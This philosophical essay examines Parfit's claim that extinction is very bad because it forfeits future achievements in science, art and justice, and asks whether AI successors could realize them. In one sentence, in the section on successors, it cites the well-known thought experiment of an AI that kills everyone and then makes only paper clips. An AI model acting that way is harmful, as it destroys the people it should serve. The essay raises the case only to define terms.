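# Human extinction as the loss of future achievements, and whether AI successors could realize them

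## Parfit's argument and what it leaves open

Almost everyone agrees that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible for the people in it. Philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would also be bad for a reason that would remain even if nobody suffered or died early. Many who think so point to the happy lives that future people would otherwise have had. Others point to the discoveries, works of art and fairer societies that future people would have created. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems might outlast humans and go on doing science and making art, so people who care about lost achievements also have to decide whether that would make up for the loss.

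The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described this way of thinking in about a page of *Reasons and Persons*, in the last of the book's 154 numbered sections. The book is about rationality, personal identity and obligations to future generations.

### Peace, 99% and 100%

Parfit asks readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before it. He asks which of the two differences is greater. He thinks most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believes the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war is "very much greater".

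Anyone who counts only deaths will get the opposite answer. With a population of eight billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and the 100% war would kill 80 million more, so the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as large as the step from there to extinction. Parfit must therefore have something besides deaths in mind. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, classes his position among "further-loss views", on which extinction is bad partly because of what it prevents, in addition to the harm of dying out. In Torres's graph of the idea, badness rises in proportion to the number of deaths and then jumps at 100%. Torres suggests that for someone who thinks the losses are as large as Parfit does, the jump on a page-sized graph might be thousands of feet high.

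What makes the jump so large is the time remaining. The Earth, Parfit writes, will stay inhabitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up "only a fraction of a second". Suppose that civilization is 5,000 years old. Then

5,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.43 seconds.

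If civilization is 10,000 years old, it fills 0.86 seconds of a day that represents a billion years, which is still a fraction of a second. The point also holds for a shorter future. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whose estimate Torres reports, considered a future of ten million years, and on that scale 5,000 years would fill about 43 seconds of the day.

These sums measure only duration. They leave open whether anything valuable would fill the rest of the day, and whether the later hours would be better than the first half-second. Parfit names two groups who would agree with his ranking but have quite different ideas of what the time is for.

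### Happiness and ideal goods

Classical utilitarians think that what matters is the total of happiness minus the total of suffering. For them, the loss from extinction is roughly the number of future people multiplied by their average net happiness. If the population stays constant and people live for 100 years on average, as Sagan supposed, some 500 trillion people would live over ten million years. If their lives were good on the whole, extinction would prevent all of that happiness. Parfit cites Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who thought the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime. Sidgwick's own example, in a sentence Torres quotes from *The Methods of Ethics*, was a universal refusal to have children, which would prevent the future happiness without anyone dying early.

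The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. These people care about what Parfit, crediting the phrase to Sidgwick, calls the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress, which he describes as the continued advance towards "a wholly just world-wide community". Extinction would prevent further achievements of all these kinds. An achievement here is a valuable result that an agent or group brings about by its own competent effort. On this view, extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements matter most and would come in future centuries.

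Philosophers now usually call such people perfectionists. Perfectionism is the view that excellence in knowledge, art, action and the like is good in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happier. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen (2023) illustrates it with Achilles' choice in the *Iliad* between a short, glorious life that ends at Troy and a long, contented one at home. He thinks it is natural to read the dilemma as a choice between two separate goods, excellence and well-being, and a person might give up one for the other.

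Mogensen also discusses a more specific version, narrow perfectionism, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Narrow perfectionists understand excellence as the full development of the capacities essential to one's own nature, such as human nature. The believers in ideal goods whom Parfit describes need not accept this, because he names the goods by their subject matter and does not connect them with human nature. The difference matters little in practice while humans are the only scientists and artists. It becomes important if other beings might take over that work, because a narrow perfectionist has to consider the nature of the being that did the work before judging how much excellence the work involved.

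In 1984 Parfit reports these values without adopting them. When he writes "My view is the view of two very different groups of people", he means that he shares their ranking of the three outcomes. He could hardly have based that ranking on classical utilitarianism, because earlier in the book he had objected that it leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with very good lives. He had no finished theory to replace it. This is probably part of the reason he turned to the two groups, since a claim accepted by people with such different values looks fairly secure even without a theory behind it.

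Parfit later moved some way towards the believers in ideal goods. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, S. J. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss a 1986 paper in which he tried out a view called "Perfectionism". On this view, losing any of the best things in life makes the outcome worse overall, even when people gain a great deal on balance. But he thought the view faced many objections, including that it was elitist and paid too little attention to suffering, and he even called it "crazy". His best things in life included the best relationships between people, creative activity and aesthetic experience, which is a different list from the sciences, the arts and justice. So it would be a mistake to treat the argument from ideal goods as Parfit's own considered position, though he set it out with sympathy and thought it was enough to support his ranking for anyone who accepted its values.

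### Why the passage comes at the end of a book on ethics

Parfit makes the nuclear comparison in a section called "How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning", which follows several pages on what the book has failed to do. He had looked for a theory of how to treat future people, which he named Theory X, but had not found one. The theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and also explain what is wrong with policies that damage the distant future. Explaining this is difficult because such policies also change which people will exist, so nobody who later lives can complain that the policies made them worse off.

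Parfit then turns to moral scepticism, the view that no moral theory could be true. Sceptics sometimes argue that people do not agree about ethics the way they do about mathematics. Parfit concedes that refuting this argument would require a theory that resolves the disagreements. He does not have one, so he gives some other reasons to keep the question open and then, in the last section, a short history of the subject.

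Parfit says that very few people before the recent past devoted their lives to non-religious ethics. They may include Buddha, Confucius, a few ancient Greeks and Romans, and much later David Hume and Sidgwick. After Sidgwick, most of the atheists who became professional moral philosophers wrote about the meaning of moral language and whether ethics can be objective, rather than which acts are right and which outcomes are good. By Parfit's account, many people have studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. On the scale of his day, the time from 1960 to the book's publication is about two thousandths of a second. Disagreement in such a young subject is poor evidence that agreement will never come, and Parfit concludes that "it is not irrational to have high hopes".

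This explains why the section discusses extinction. Hope for a subject at such an early stage depends on there being later people to work it out. Parfit also thinks that progress could be greatest in non-religious ethics, because it is the least advanced of the arts and sciences. The philosopher Simon Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, goes further, taking progress in ethics to be Parfit's primary reason for ranking the outcomes as he does. That seems to overstate its role. Parfit's stated reasons for the ranking are the happiness that utilitarians care about and the whole range of ideal goods, and he picks out ethics afterwards as the field with the most room for progress.

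Coghlan prefers to extend the argument to the full range of human achievement, including literature, law and medicine. He notes that some readers will think religious traditions accomplished more in ethics than Parfit allows. They may be right, but this would change the argument little, because ethics would have less progress left to make than Parfit thought, while the prospects of physics and music would stay the same.

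Parfit himself says that there "could" be higher achievements in all of the arts and sciences. He reports that believers in ideal goods think the highest achievements "would" come in future centuries. Their claim is considerably stronger, and one could reasonably doubt it, especially for the arts.

### The argument step by step

Parfit gives the reasoning of the believers in ideal goods in four sentences. Spelled out, it has four stated premises.

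1. The sciences, the arts and moral progress matter in themselves, and the mere sum of happiness matters little.
2. Among these goods, the highest achievements matter most.
3. The highest achievements would come in future centuries.
4. Human extinction would prevent them.

These premises imply that extinction would prevent what matters most. It would be extremely bad only if it is also bad when a good thing fails to happen, even if nobody is left to miss it. Parfit thought so, though many philosophers do not. Ranking the three outcomes requires two premises beyond these four, which Parfit leaves unstated.

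5. The survivors of the 99% war would recover, and they or their descendants would go on to the highest achievements.
6. If humanity died out, nobody else would do what humanity would have done.

Premise 2 has a strong and a weak reading. Mogensen finds the strong one in the passage, a "maximax" criterion, as he calls it, which ranks possible worlds purely by the highest value that the most perfect individuals in them achieve. By this criterion, a future with a single supreme work of art and nothing else of note is better than one with a thousand works that each fall just short of it. But "what matters most" does not imply this, since lesser achievements can matter too, only less. The weaker reading also makes the argument more robust, because the loss of lesser achievements would still matter even if the greatest achievement already lay in the past. On the maximax criterion, extinction would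 then involve no loss of ideal goods.

The argument depends heavily on premise 5, on recovery. If the survivors could never rebuild, the 99% war would already have prevented humanity's highest achievements, and the deaths of the remaining 1% would add little to that particular loss. The survivors' biological prospects look good. Torres mentions estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist, which range from 150 to 40,000 people, and 1% of eight billion is 80 million. It is much harder to know whether scattered survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild universities, orchestras and courts, and Parfit says only that the difference between the two wars "may" be the difference between a tiny fraction of history and all the rest.

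Simple arithmetic shows how confident one would have to be that the survivors of the 99% war would still reach the future achievements. Suppose that these achievements are so valuable that even billions of deaths matter little in comparison, and that one can multiply their value by the chance of getting them. Suppose also that peace would make them certain, and that the survivors would reach them with probability *p*. Going from peace to the 99% war then lowers the chance of reaching them by 1 − *p*, and going from the war to extinction lowers it by *p*. The step to extinction is the greater one only if *p* is above one half, and it is more than ten times as great only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. If peace offers only a probability *q* of reaching the achievements, the thresholds fall to *q*/2 and 10*q*/11. So the claim that the difference is very much greater requires that the 99%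 war would lower humanity's chances only slightly. It does not require a quick recovery, since a thousand years of rebuilding would take up less than a tenth of a second of Parfit's day.

Premise 6 is easy to overlook, because in 1984 nobody else was an obvious candidate. But rational beings may exist elsewhere in the universe. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, and Mogensen mentions the prospect of one that gains technological mastery after us. Such a species would have the same billion years available to it as humanity. Human beings might also build machines that continue the work.

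If others produced great achievements after humanity's extinction, how much would still be lost depends partly on how we read premise 2. On the maximax criterion, a single alien composer greater than any future human one could make all future human music redundant. If every achievement counts for something, losing humanity's music would still be a loss, because it would have added to the alien's. Premise 4 would be true by definition if it were only about human achievements, since extinction would prevent those. But premise 2 would then have to say that human achievements matter most because they are human, and Parfit attributes no such belief to the people he describes.

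### Descendants, successors and supra-humans

In this argument, a successor is a non-human being that carries on civilization after humans are gone. In recent discussions, it is usually an AI system. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which the human species ends whether or not it has successors, from final extinction, in which it ends without any. If people built a population of intelligent machines and then gradually died out, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

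Torres uses "successor" more loosely, for "anything that succeeds or comes after us". This includes the AI system that, in a well-known thought experiment, kills everyone and then makes only paper clips. Torres uses a separate term, "normative extinction", for cases where our successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. In the stricter sense, the paper-clip maker is not a successor because it does not carry on civilization, so the extinction it caused would be final as well as terminal.

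In the war that Parfit imagined in 1984, everyone dies and nothing takes humanity's place, so the extinction is both terminal and final. This is probably why he does not say whether those who reach the highest achievements must be human. He writes of "mankind" and of "human history", but when he lists what matters he mentions only the sciences, the arts and justice. Some later writers, unlike Parfit, define humanity in ways that avoid the question. Torres notes that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. On definitions like these, an AI system could count as part of humanity, and its achievements would then be humanity's by definition.

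In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit said that we would soon have greater powers to transform "ourselves and our successors", and that our descendants could spread through the galaxy. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), which he submitted the day before he died, opens with a case in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in exchange for having no children, so that human history ends without violence. He thought that this would probably be very much worse than going on, given what "our successors" could achieve in the next million or billion years. In both works the successors seem to be later people, and the article describes the loss as there being "no future people".

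The closing passage of the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017) goes a little further. If humanity survives the next few centuries, Parfit writes, our "descendants or successors" could end the risks to its survival by spreading through the galaxy, and "future humans, or supra-humans" may achieve great goods that we cannot now imagine. He borrows Nietzsche's image of an "open sea", which also appears in the epigraph to *Reasons and Persons*, so he evidently had the older book in mind. He also comes close to premise 6 when he says that some recent evidence suggests the universe contains no other rational beings, in which case it matters "even more" whether anyone comes after us. Presumably he thought that if other rational beings did exist, this would matter less but would still matter.

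These phrases show that Parfit did not limit the value of the future to people like us, which fits his view that strict identity over time is not what matters in a person's survival. They are weaker evidence about whether he would include machines. "Descendants or successors" may refer to two kinds of being or repeat one idea. "Supra-humans" most naturally suggests beings who began as humans and improved themselves. The passage does not mention artificial intelligence. Great goods that we cannot imagine also need not be achievements in science or art.

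Parfit's 1984 argument therefore has a gap concerning AI. Suppose the last human died peacefully, and AI systems then found the moral theory Parfit had been looking for and wrote better music than any human had. Human extinction would not have prevented the highest achievements, so premise 6 would be false. Someone who believes in ideal goods could still regret the outcome, but only by also claiming that what the machines did was not really an achievement, or that it mattered for humans to be the ones who did it.

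## Whether the highest achievements are still to come

Parfit's believers in ideal goods think that the highest achievements matter most and would come in future centuries. They expect these achievements to come later almost entirely because of the length of time remaining. Parfit adds that there "could clearly be higher achievements" in the struggle for a just world. This is hard to dispute, because no such world has existed yet. It is much less clear that the best work in science and art is still to come.

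People produce achievements by attempting them, so a century in which a million people write music offers more chances of a masterpiece than one in which a thousand do. It therefore makes sense to compare the past and the future by the number of attempts rather than the number of years.

### A lottery of attempts

Suppose that the quality of every attempt in some field, past or future, is an independent random draw from the same distribution. Each attempt is then equally likely to be the best of all. The chance that the best lies ahead is therefore just the future's share of all attempts:

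future attempts ÷ (past attempts + future attempts).

The chance that the highest achievement is still to come is 50% if there is one future attempt for each past one, and 99% if there are 99. If civilization is 5,000 years old and people keep making attempts at the same yearly rate for Parfit's billion years, the chance is about 99.9995%. The physicist Krug gives the general result in *Records in a changing world*, and it holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

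The same reasoning shows how rarely anyone would set a new record. The second attempt has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and the *n*th has a chance of 1/*n*. If people have made *m* attempts so far and will eventually have made 100*m*, the expected number of future records is

1/(*m* + 1) + 1/(*m* + 2) + … + 1/(100*m*) ≈ ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

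So if a field has had a million attempts and will have 99 million more, only four or five of the later ones would set a record by surpassing everything before them. Even over Parfit's billion years, there would be only about 12 records in each field. A believer in ideal goods who cares only about new records is therefore hoping for very few events over a very long time.

How much higher the new peaks would be depends on the distribution of quality. In the field with a million past attempts, if quality has a ceiling and attempts are spread evenly below it, the best so far is probably within a few millionths of the ceiling, so the future peak would be barely higher. If the distribution is exponential, the expected best rises from about 14.4 times the average attempt to 19.0 times, an increase of roughly a third. If it has a heavy tail, in which the chance of exceeding a level is inversely proportional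 to the square of that level, the best would typically become ten times as good. Nobody knows which distribution best describes symphonies, or whether their quality can be meaningfully measured this way.

The prospects for higher achievements improve if people can recombine earlier work. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that the best idea can keep improving exponentially, even without a heavy tail, if the number of draws grows combinatorially. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and under an exponential distribution the best of them improves in proportion to *n*. This helps only if somebody can search that many combinations, which would be difficult for composers.

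### Research that gets harder

In science, past and future attempts are not alike, because researchers tend to find the easy results first and leave harder problems to those who come later. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this by comparing growth in various outputs with the number of researchers working on them. Doubling the density of computer chips at the pace of Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in Asterisk that criticizes their conclusion, also cites their finding that yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research effort behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year, according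 to *Below the Surface* (2026).

The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found does not imply that the best results are in the past. They measure percentage growth per researcher. Chip density kept doubling throughout the period they studied, and each doubling added more transistors than all the earlier doublings combined. The best chip is still to come as long as density keeps growing, however expensive that growth becomes.

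The trend does make it doubtful that progress can keep its pace for long. If research productivity falls by 5% a year, research effort has to double about every 14 years to keep growth constant. Over a thousand years, effort would have to double about 70 times, which no human population could sustain. Growth would have to slow, though knowledge could keep accumulating.

Economists also disagree about whether ideas have become scarce. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed US firms' patents over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Asterisk puts the increase at 50% since 1977, though the data vary enough that the rise might not be real. It also says that breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, have tripled per research dollar. The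 article's explanation is that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. This seriously challenges the economic interpretation of Bloom's numbers. Both sides' evidence bears only indirectly on Parfit's premise, because achievements such as a theory of gravity are not patented.

Studies of "disruptive" research come closer to the question. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 105 studies in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* and found that the large majority report a decline. Three of the five researchers had reported such a decline in *Nature* in 2023, and critics question both the measure and the size of the effect. But even if the decline is real, the most relevant of the 105 studies is fairly encouraging. Among 41 million papers, the share that were disruptive fell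 from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable. Those papers keep adding candidates for the greatest discovery.

### Growing powers

Later researchers also have advantages, since there are more of them, they have better instruments, and they build on earlier findings. Athletics offers a comparison. If the number of competitors grows by 8% from one Olympic Games to the next, the lottery model implies about a 7% chance of a new record at a given Games. Krug reports that this was too low to explain how often Olympic records fell. Other researchers therefore assumed that the athletes themselves improve steadily, and in that model new records continue at a constant rate.

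Physicists are more like the improving athletes than like players in a lottery, because each generation learns what the last one discovered. But their ability has to improve faster than the problems get harder. Otherwise they could reach a last record, after which more time would not help. Another of Krug's results shows how this can happen. When attempts are spread evenly below a ceiling that keeps falling at a suitable rate, the expected number of records is finite, even if the attempts go on forever.

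AI could change this balance more than anything else. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that automating research might raise output far more than increasing difficulty lowers it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the decade after AI research effort catches up with human effort could bring more than 300 years of technological progress at the usual rate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a split among economists. Some expect the steps hardest to automate to hold back the rest, but in a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can keep accelerating despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

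These estimates support the claim that greater scientific achievements lie ahead. They give weaker support to Parfit's argument as a whole, because the same systems might make the discoveries without us.

### Shakespeare and Bach

Art has no measure of progress like chip density, and perhaps no goal that artists get closer to over time. Mogensen sets aside the question of whether "the likes of Shakespeare or Bach will ever be surpassed". Many people doubt that they will be, and their doubt deserves some weight.

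Suppose that for every play written by the time of Shakespeare's death in 1616, people have written ten since. On the lottery model, there would be a one in eleven chance that the best play was among the early ones. Anyone who thinks it was has some evidence against this model. The evidence is weak, though, because people choose Shakespeare as their example for the very reason that he seems unsurpassed. Among a dozen arts with the same ratio of old to new work, about one would have its best work in the early period by luck alone. Shakespeare's plays have also had four centuries of performances and school lessons, which no new play can match.

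The model predicts that an art form will seem to have had its golden age near the beginning, even if talent never declines. The first hundred works produce about five records on average, counting the very first work as one, and the next 9,900 produce about five more. This suggests that higher artistic achievements are most likely to come from new forms, such as film at the end of the nineteenth century.

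It may be impossible to rank a great film against a great fugue. If neither is better and they are not exactly equal, the film has not surpassed the fugue, and there may never be a single highest achievement in art. Losing all the great films would still seem a considerable loss to someone who cares about art, and the claim that the *highest* works are yet to come describes that loss poorly.

Data about art are scarce. The inventory by Wu and colleagues includes a study of Brazilian forró music and one of 11,000 Japanese woodblock prints. Both found declining disruptiveness, though it remained stable within particular schools of printmaking. Neither study measured how good the works were. Bach might well have scored low for disruptiveness, because he spent much of his life perfecting forms that some of his contemporaries already found old-fashioned.

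### First ascents and later ones

Thomas Hurka's single-peak principle, which Mogensen discusses, also gives a philosophical reason to expect decline. Under this principle, the first person to climb a certain mountain or prove a certain theorem achieves the most, and later repetitions are worth less and less, until they are worth nothing. Mogensen infers that the value of what humanity achieves must eventually decline in a long future unless there are enough possible achievements.

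Mountaineering shows how quickly this can happen. Climbers made the first ascents of all fourteen mountains higher than 8,000 metres between 1950 and 1964. They then found other firsts to attempt, such as climbing Everest without bottled oxygen, which Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler did in 1978. Whether that was a new achievement or a variation on an old one depends on how finely we divide achievements, and the principle does not settle this. If every new route counts, the supply of firsts may last a very long time, but later ones will presumably matter less.

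The problem is probably most serious for fundamental science. Mathematics has infinitely many theorems to prove, but there may be only a limited number of basic laws of nature to discover, and nobody can discover evolution by natural selection a second time. The problem is less serious for art, since a second great tragedy does not repeat the first. The principle applies poorly to justice. If a wholly just society lasted for a thousand years, few people would say that its last centuries were worth nothing because they only repeated its first.

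Even where the principle applies, it implies an eventual decline but not when the peak comes. If the most valuable discoveries are also the hardest, they will tend to come late, shortly before the supply runs out. Parfit's believers in ideal goods can therefore accept Mogensen's inference and still think that the peak is thousands of years away. But they would have to give up the idea that a longer future always brings more of what they value.

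Mogensen also describes a more familiar fear, that people will come to prefer comfort and distraction to difficult work, as in Huxley's *Brave New World* or Pixar's *WALL-E*. He presents this as a common theme of cultural pessimism and offers no evidence that it is happening. If it did, it could cause decline long before anyone ran out of things to achieve.

### How much the peak matters

A later decline weakens the case against extinction only on some ways of counting achievements. On the maximax criterion that Mogensen finds in Parfit's sentence, only the best achievement matters, so nothing after the peak makes any difference. Mogensen notes that one may find a similar view in Nietzsche, and that Hurka criticizes it.

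The view is hardest to accept for moral progress. If we score societies by how just they are, then on this view a perfectly just town that lasted a year would count for as much as a perfectly just world that lasted a million years. Nobody who hoped for "a wholly just world-wide community" would be satisfied with the town. The view is somewhat more plausible for science and art, because we tend to remember periods for their greatest works.

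The "Perfectionism" that Parfit tried out in 1986 also gives priority to the best things, but it allows a second supreme achievement to add to the value of the first. *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* objects that lives can contain the best things and still be barely worth living, if they also contain enough suffering or frustration. Likewise, a history could include magnificent achievements and still be miserable for most of the people in it.

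Hurka thinks that averaging, or something close to it, is more plausible for excellence than for well-being. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose film career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980 to make wine, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*. His later films may be real achievements, but they fall below the standard he had set. If the same holds for humanity, a future of decent but lesser work could make our history worse, even though nothing bad happens in it. It is not obvious that the same does hold, because we may judge Coppola's career by its average when we compare him with other directors, without thinking that the world would be better without his later films.

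An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a history contains achievements worth 3, 7 and 9, and either stops now or continues with four more, worth 5, 6, 10 and 4.

| | Sum | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops now | 19 | 9 | 6.33 |
| Continues | 44 | 10 | 6.29 |

Continuing gives a larger sum and a higher highest achievement, but stopping gives a slightly higher average. If the future's best achievement were worth 8 instead of 10, the highest achievement would be worth 9 either way, so someone who cared only about that would have no reason to prefer continuing. The sum would still be larger with continuing, at 42 compared with 19.

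## Whether achievements that never happen are a loss

If the last people died before humanity's highest achievements, nobody would be left to miss them. A symphony that is never written never belonged to anyone, unlike the books readers lose when a library burns down, and some philosophers doubt that its absence could be bad at all.

Extinction could destroy existing achievements and prevent future ones, and these two losses are easy to confuse. Torres traces the idea that extinction would destroy valuable things to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator survives a plague that kills everyone else. He lists what has gone with humanity, including poetry, sculpture, music, theatre and laughter, and is mostly mourning things that people already had. Parfit's believers in ideal goods care chiefly about works and discoveries that do not exist yet, a concern that is harder to defend.

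One defense of the view that achievements that never happen are a loss uses a past extinction as an example. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, imagines that humanity had ended in 1900, which would have deprived the world of all the good that people have done and enjoyed since. Nobody would have known that general relativity and antibiotics were missing, but history still seems worse without them. The test is not quite fair, though, because we already know and value these things, whereas nobody mourns the great novel that a couple's third child might have written if they had not stopped at two.

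### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much like dying and being dead. Nearly everyone thinks the process is bad if it involves suffering or early death. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only so far as the process is, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children and the last generation lived comfortably. On further-loss views, the state of being extinct can also be bad, so the same peaceful ending could be a catastrophe. Torres also describes pro-extinctionists, who think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

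Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, gives one possible reason for it. Once humanity has gone, nobody is left to suffer from its absence, so the absence harms nobody, and perhaps nothing can be bad unless it harms someone. But that last step assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove. Someone who believes in ideal goods will reject it, because if a discovery is good in itself, whether or not it benefits anyone, its absence can be bad without harming anyone.

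Equivalence theorists can still partly explain why extinction seems to threaten science and art. People who knew that humanity was ending would probably suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not. Torres cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that many of us would become despondent and detached from much of what gives our lives value. An astronomer planning a telescope that takes 40 years to build might well give up. Equivalence theorists can count her loss of purpose because it harms a living person. If extinction came without warning, nobody would suffer this harm, but the telescope's discoveries would still never be made.

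### Whether anyone could complain

Some philosophers approach the question through T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Roughly, this theory holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people can reject a principle only because of what it would do to individuals. In 2017 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns used it to examine four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. People who never exist cannot object to anything. The end of civilization gives no individual a complaint either, except that living people may be distressed to know that their progress will come to nothing, which she counts as psychological harm. She concludes, in a passage Torres quotes, that nobody could reasonably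 reject a principle permitting extinction that had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests", so such an extinction would not be wrong.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, reply that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong earlier generations, who gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for posterity, because extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Those generations may be victims, but their complaint looks limited. Soldiers who died in the Second World War have already benefited several generations, and it is not obvious that they would have much of a grievance if the benefits stopped in the year 3000. Jonathan Knutzen focuses instead on the damage extinction would do to the collective meaning of human history.

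A believer in ideal goods can reply more simply by accepting Finneron-Burns's conclusion and denying that it conflicts with Parfit's. She asks which acts are wrong, while Parfit asks which outcomes are worse. If an asteroid that nobody could deflect killed everyone, nobody would have acted wrongly, but we could still ask how much worse this was than an impact that left survivors. Scanlon himself accepts that some reasons to protect valuable things, such as natural wonders, do not come from any individual's claims. The drawback of this reply is that if people ended science by freely deciding not to have children, a believer in ideal goods could call the result terrible but, on this theory, could not say that they had wronged anyone.

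### Whether more of a good thing is better

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) challenges the claim about outcomes. Humanity will presumably die out at some point, and he argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter when.

The view that it makes no impersonal difference when humanity dies out is most plausible if we value only the existence of human beings. It will always be true that they existed, and another 10,000 years would only add more of the same. But the date of extinction affects which achievements history contains. If humanity had died out in 1680, there would have been no *Principia* from Newton, no music by Bach and no theory of evolution. Someone who thinks this would have made no impersonal difference has to say that humanity's achievements as a whole are no better for including those. That is hard to believe about 1680, though it might be true of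 some distant date after which people would only repeat what others had done.

Lenman does not think it foolish to care about the survival of the species. People want successors who will think about them and their work, and he thinks this wish can be part of a good life. It gives a composer today a reason to hope for listeners in 2100. But this reason is personal and presumably weakens for times further in the future, so it could hardly make the loss of a billion years far worse than the deaths of nearly everyone alive.

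A related objection begins with a well-known complaint about utilitarianism, that we have reason to make people happy but not to make happy people. In 2025, Owen Clifton of Queen's University in Ontario used it against the view that extinction is bad because it would end rational activity. He writes that we have reason "to make people rational, not to make rational people". It is good for existing people to reason well, but this gives us no reason to create more reasoners. The same seems to hold for achievement, since we may have reason to help people achieve things without having any reason to create achievers.

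The slogan sounds much less convincing when applied to works. Hardly anyone would say that we have reason to make symphonies good but not to make good symphonies. A composer who could write a good symphony or none at all has some reason to write it, even though leaving it unwritten would not wrong the symphony. So if the value of an achievement lies in the result, Clifton's objection is much weaker. If the value lies in the composer's exercise of skill, the objection remains strong, because composing is then part of someone's life, as reasoning and happiness are. Even if the value lies in the result, Parfit's believers need a further argument. Composers usually write for an audience that will exist anyway, and a reason to write for that audience may not be a reason to create composers and audiences.

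Clifton also argues that utilitarians cannot explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not, since a dystopia with enough people might contain more net happiness. A dystopia might also contain more great art, if its rulers were rich and had good taste. Believers in ideal goods have a partial answer, because they also value justice, which a dystopia lacks. They would still have to say how much good science and art would make up for injustice.

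### Weighing achievements against welfare

Fanciullo thinks this kind of weighing is a problem for anyone who adds another value to the welfare of future lives. His main targets are views on which humanity is valuable for its own sake, as Johann Frick holds, but the argument applies to achievement too. He compares extinction with two futures. In the first, every life is barely worth living, and survival seems better than extinction. In the second, every life falls just short of being worth living, and extinction seems better. He then turns the first future into the second by changing one life at a time, and at some point survival must stop being better.

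For someone who counts only welfare, that point comes when the bad lives balance the good ones. Suppose that a barely good life is worth 1 and a barely bad one −1. Start with equal numbers of each and turn *k* of the good lives into bad ones, which makes total welfare −2*k*. If survival also brings some additional value *V*, it is better than extinction only as long as

*V* > 2*k*.

If *V* is 2 or less, the first change tips the balance. Fanciullo objects that the supposedly great value of humanity would then be no more than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one. If *V* is larger, the balance tips after *V*/2 changes, and he sees no principled way to determine how large *V* is. With the 500 trillion future lives that Sagan's assumptions allow, any *V* between 2 and 500 trillion would fit our judgments about the two extreme futures.

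One could avoid giving *V* an exact size by saying that some of the futures in between are only roughly as good as extinction. Fanciullo illustrates this with Parfit's question of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Perhaps neither was, yet one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. But there must still be a first future on the list that is definitely worse than extinction, and Fanciullo thinks that any choice of that future would be arbitrary.

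He concedes that this does not refute such views, because *V* could have a definite size that we cannot discover. The problem should probably worry believers in ideal goods less than he suggests. Governments fund both telescopes and hospitals without an agreed rate of exchange between them, and we do not conclude that astronomy is worthless. The welfare view also has an unclear boundary, between a life barely worth living and one that falls just short.

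In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo answers part of his own earlier argument. He distinguishes views on which the additional value is outright from views on which it is conditional, and finds that many of the conditional views avoid his earlier objection entirely, though they face a further challenge. Presumably they avoid it because a conditional value, however large, vanishes when its condition fails. If the condition is that future lives are not bad on balance, then even if *V* were a trillion, survival would stop being better as soon as those lives became bad on balance.

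This approach works better for the value of humanity than for achievement. Olivier Messiaen wrote most of his *Quartet for the End of Time* in a German prisoner-of-war camp, where he and three other prisoners first performed it in January 1941. The misery around him did not make it a lesser work. If achievements keep their value in bad conditions, people who believe in ideal goods have to treat that value as unconditional and accept that nobody knows exactly how much weight it has.

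### When good lives cancel other goods

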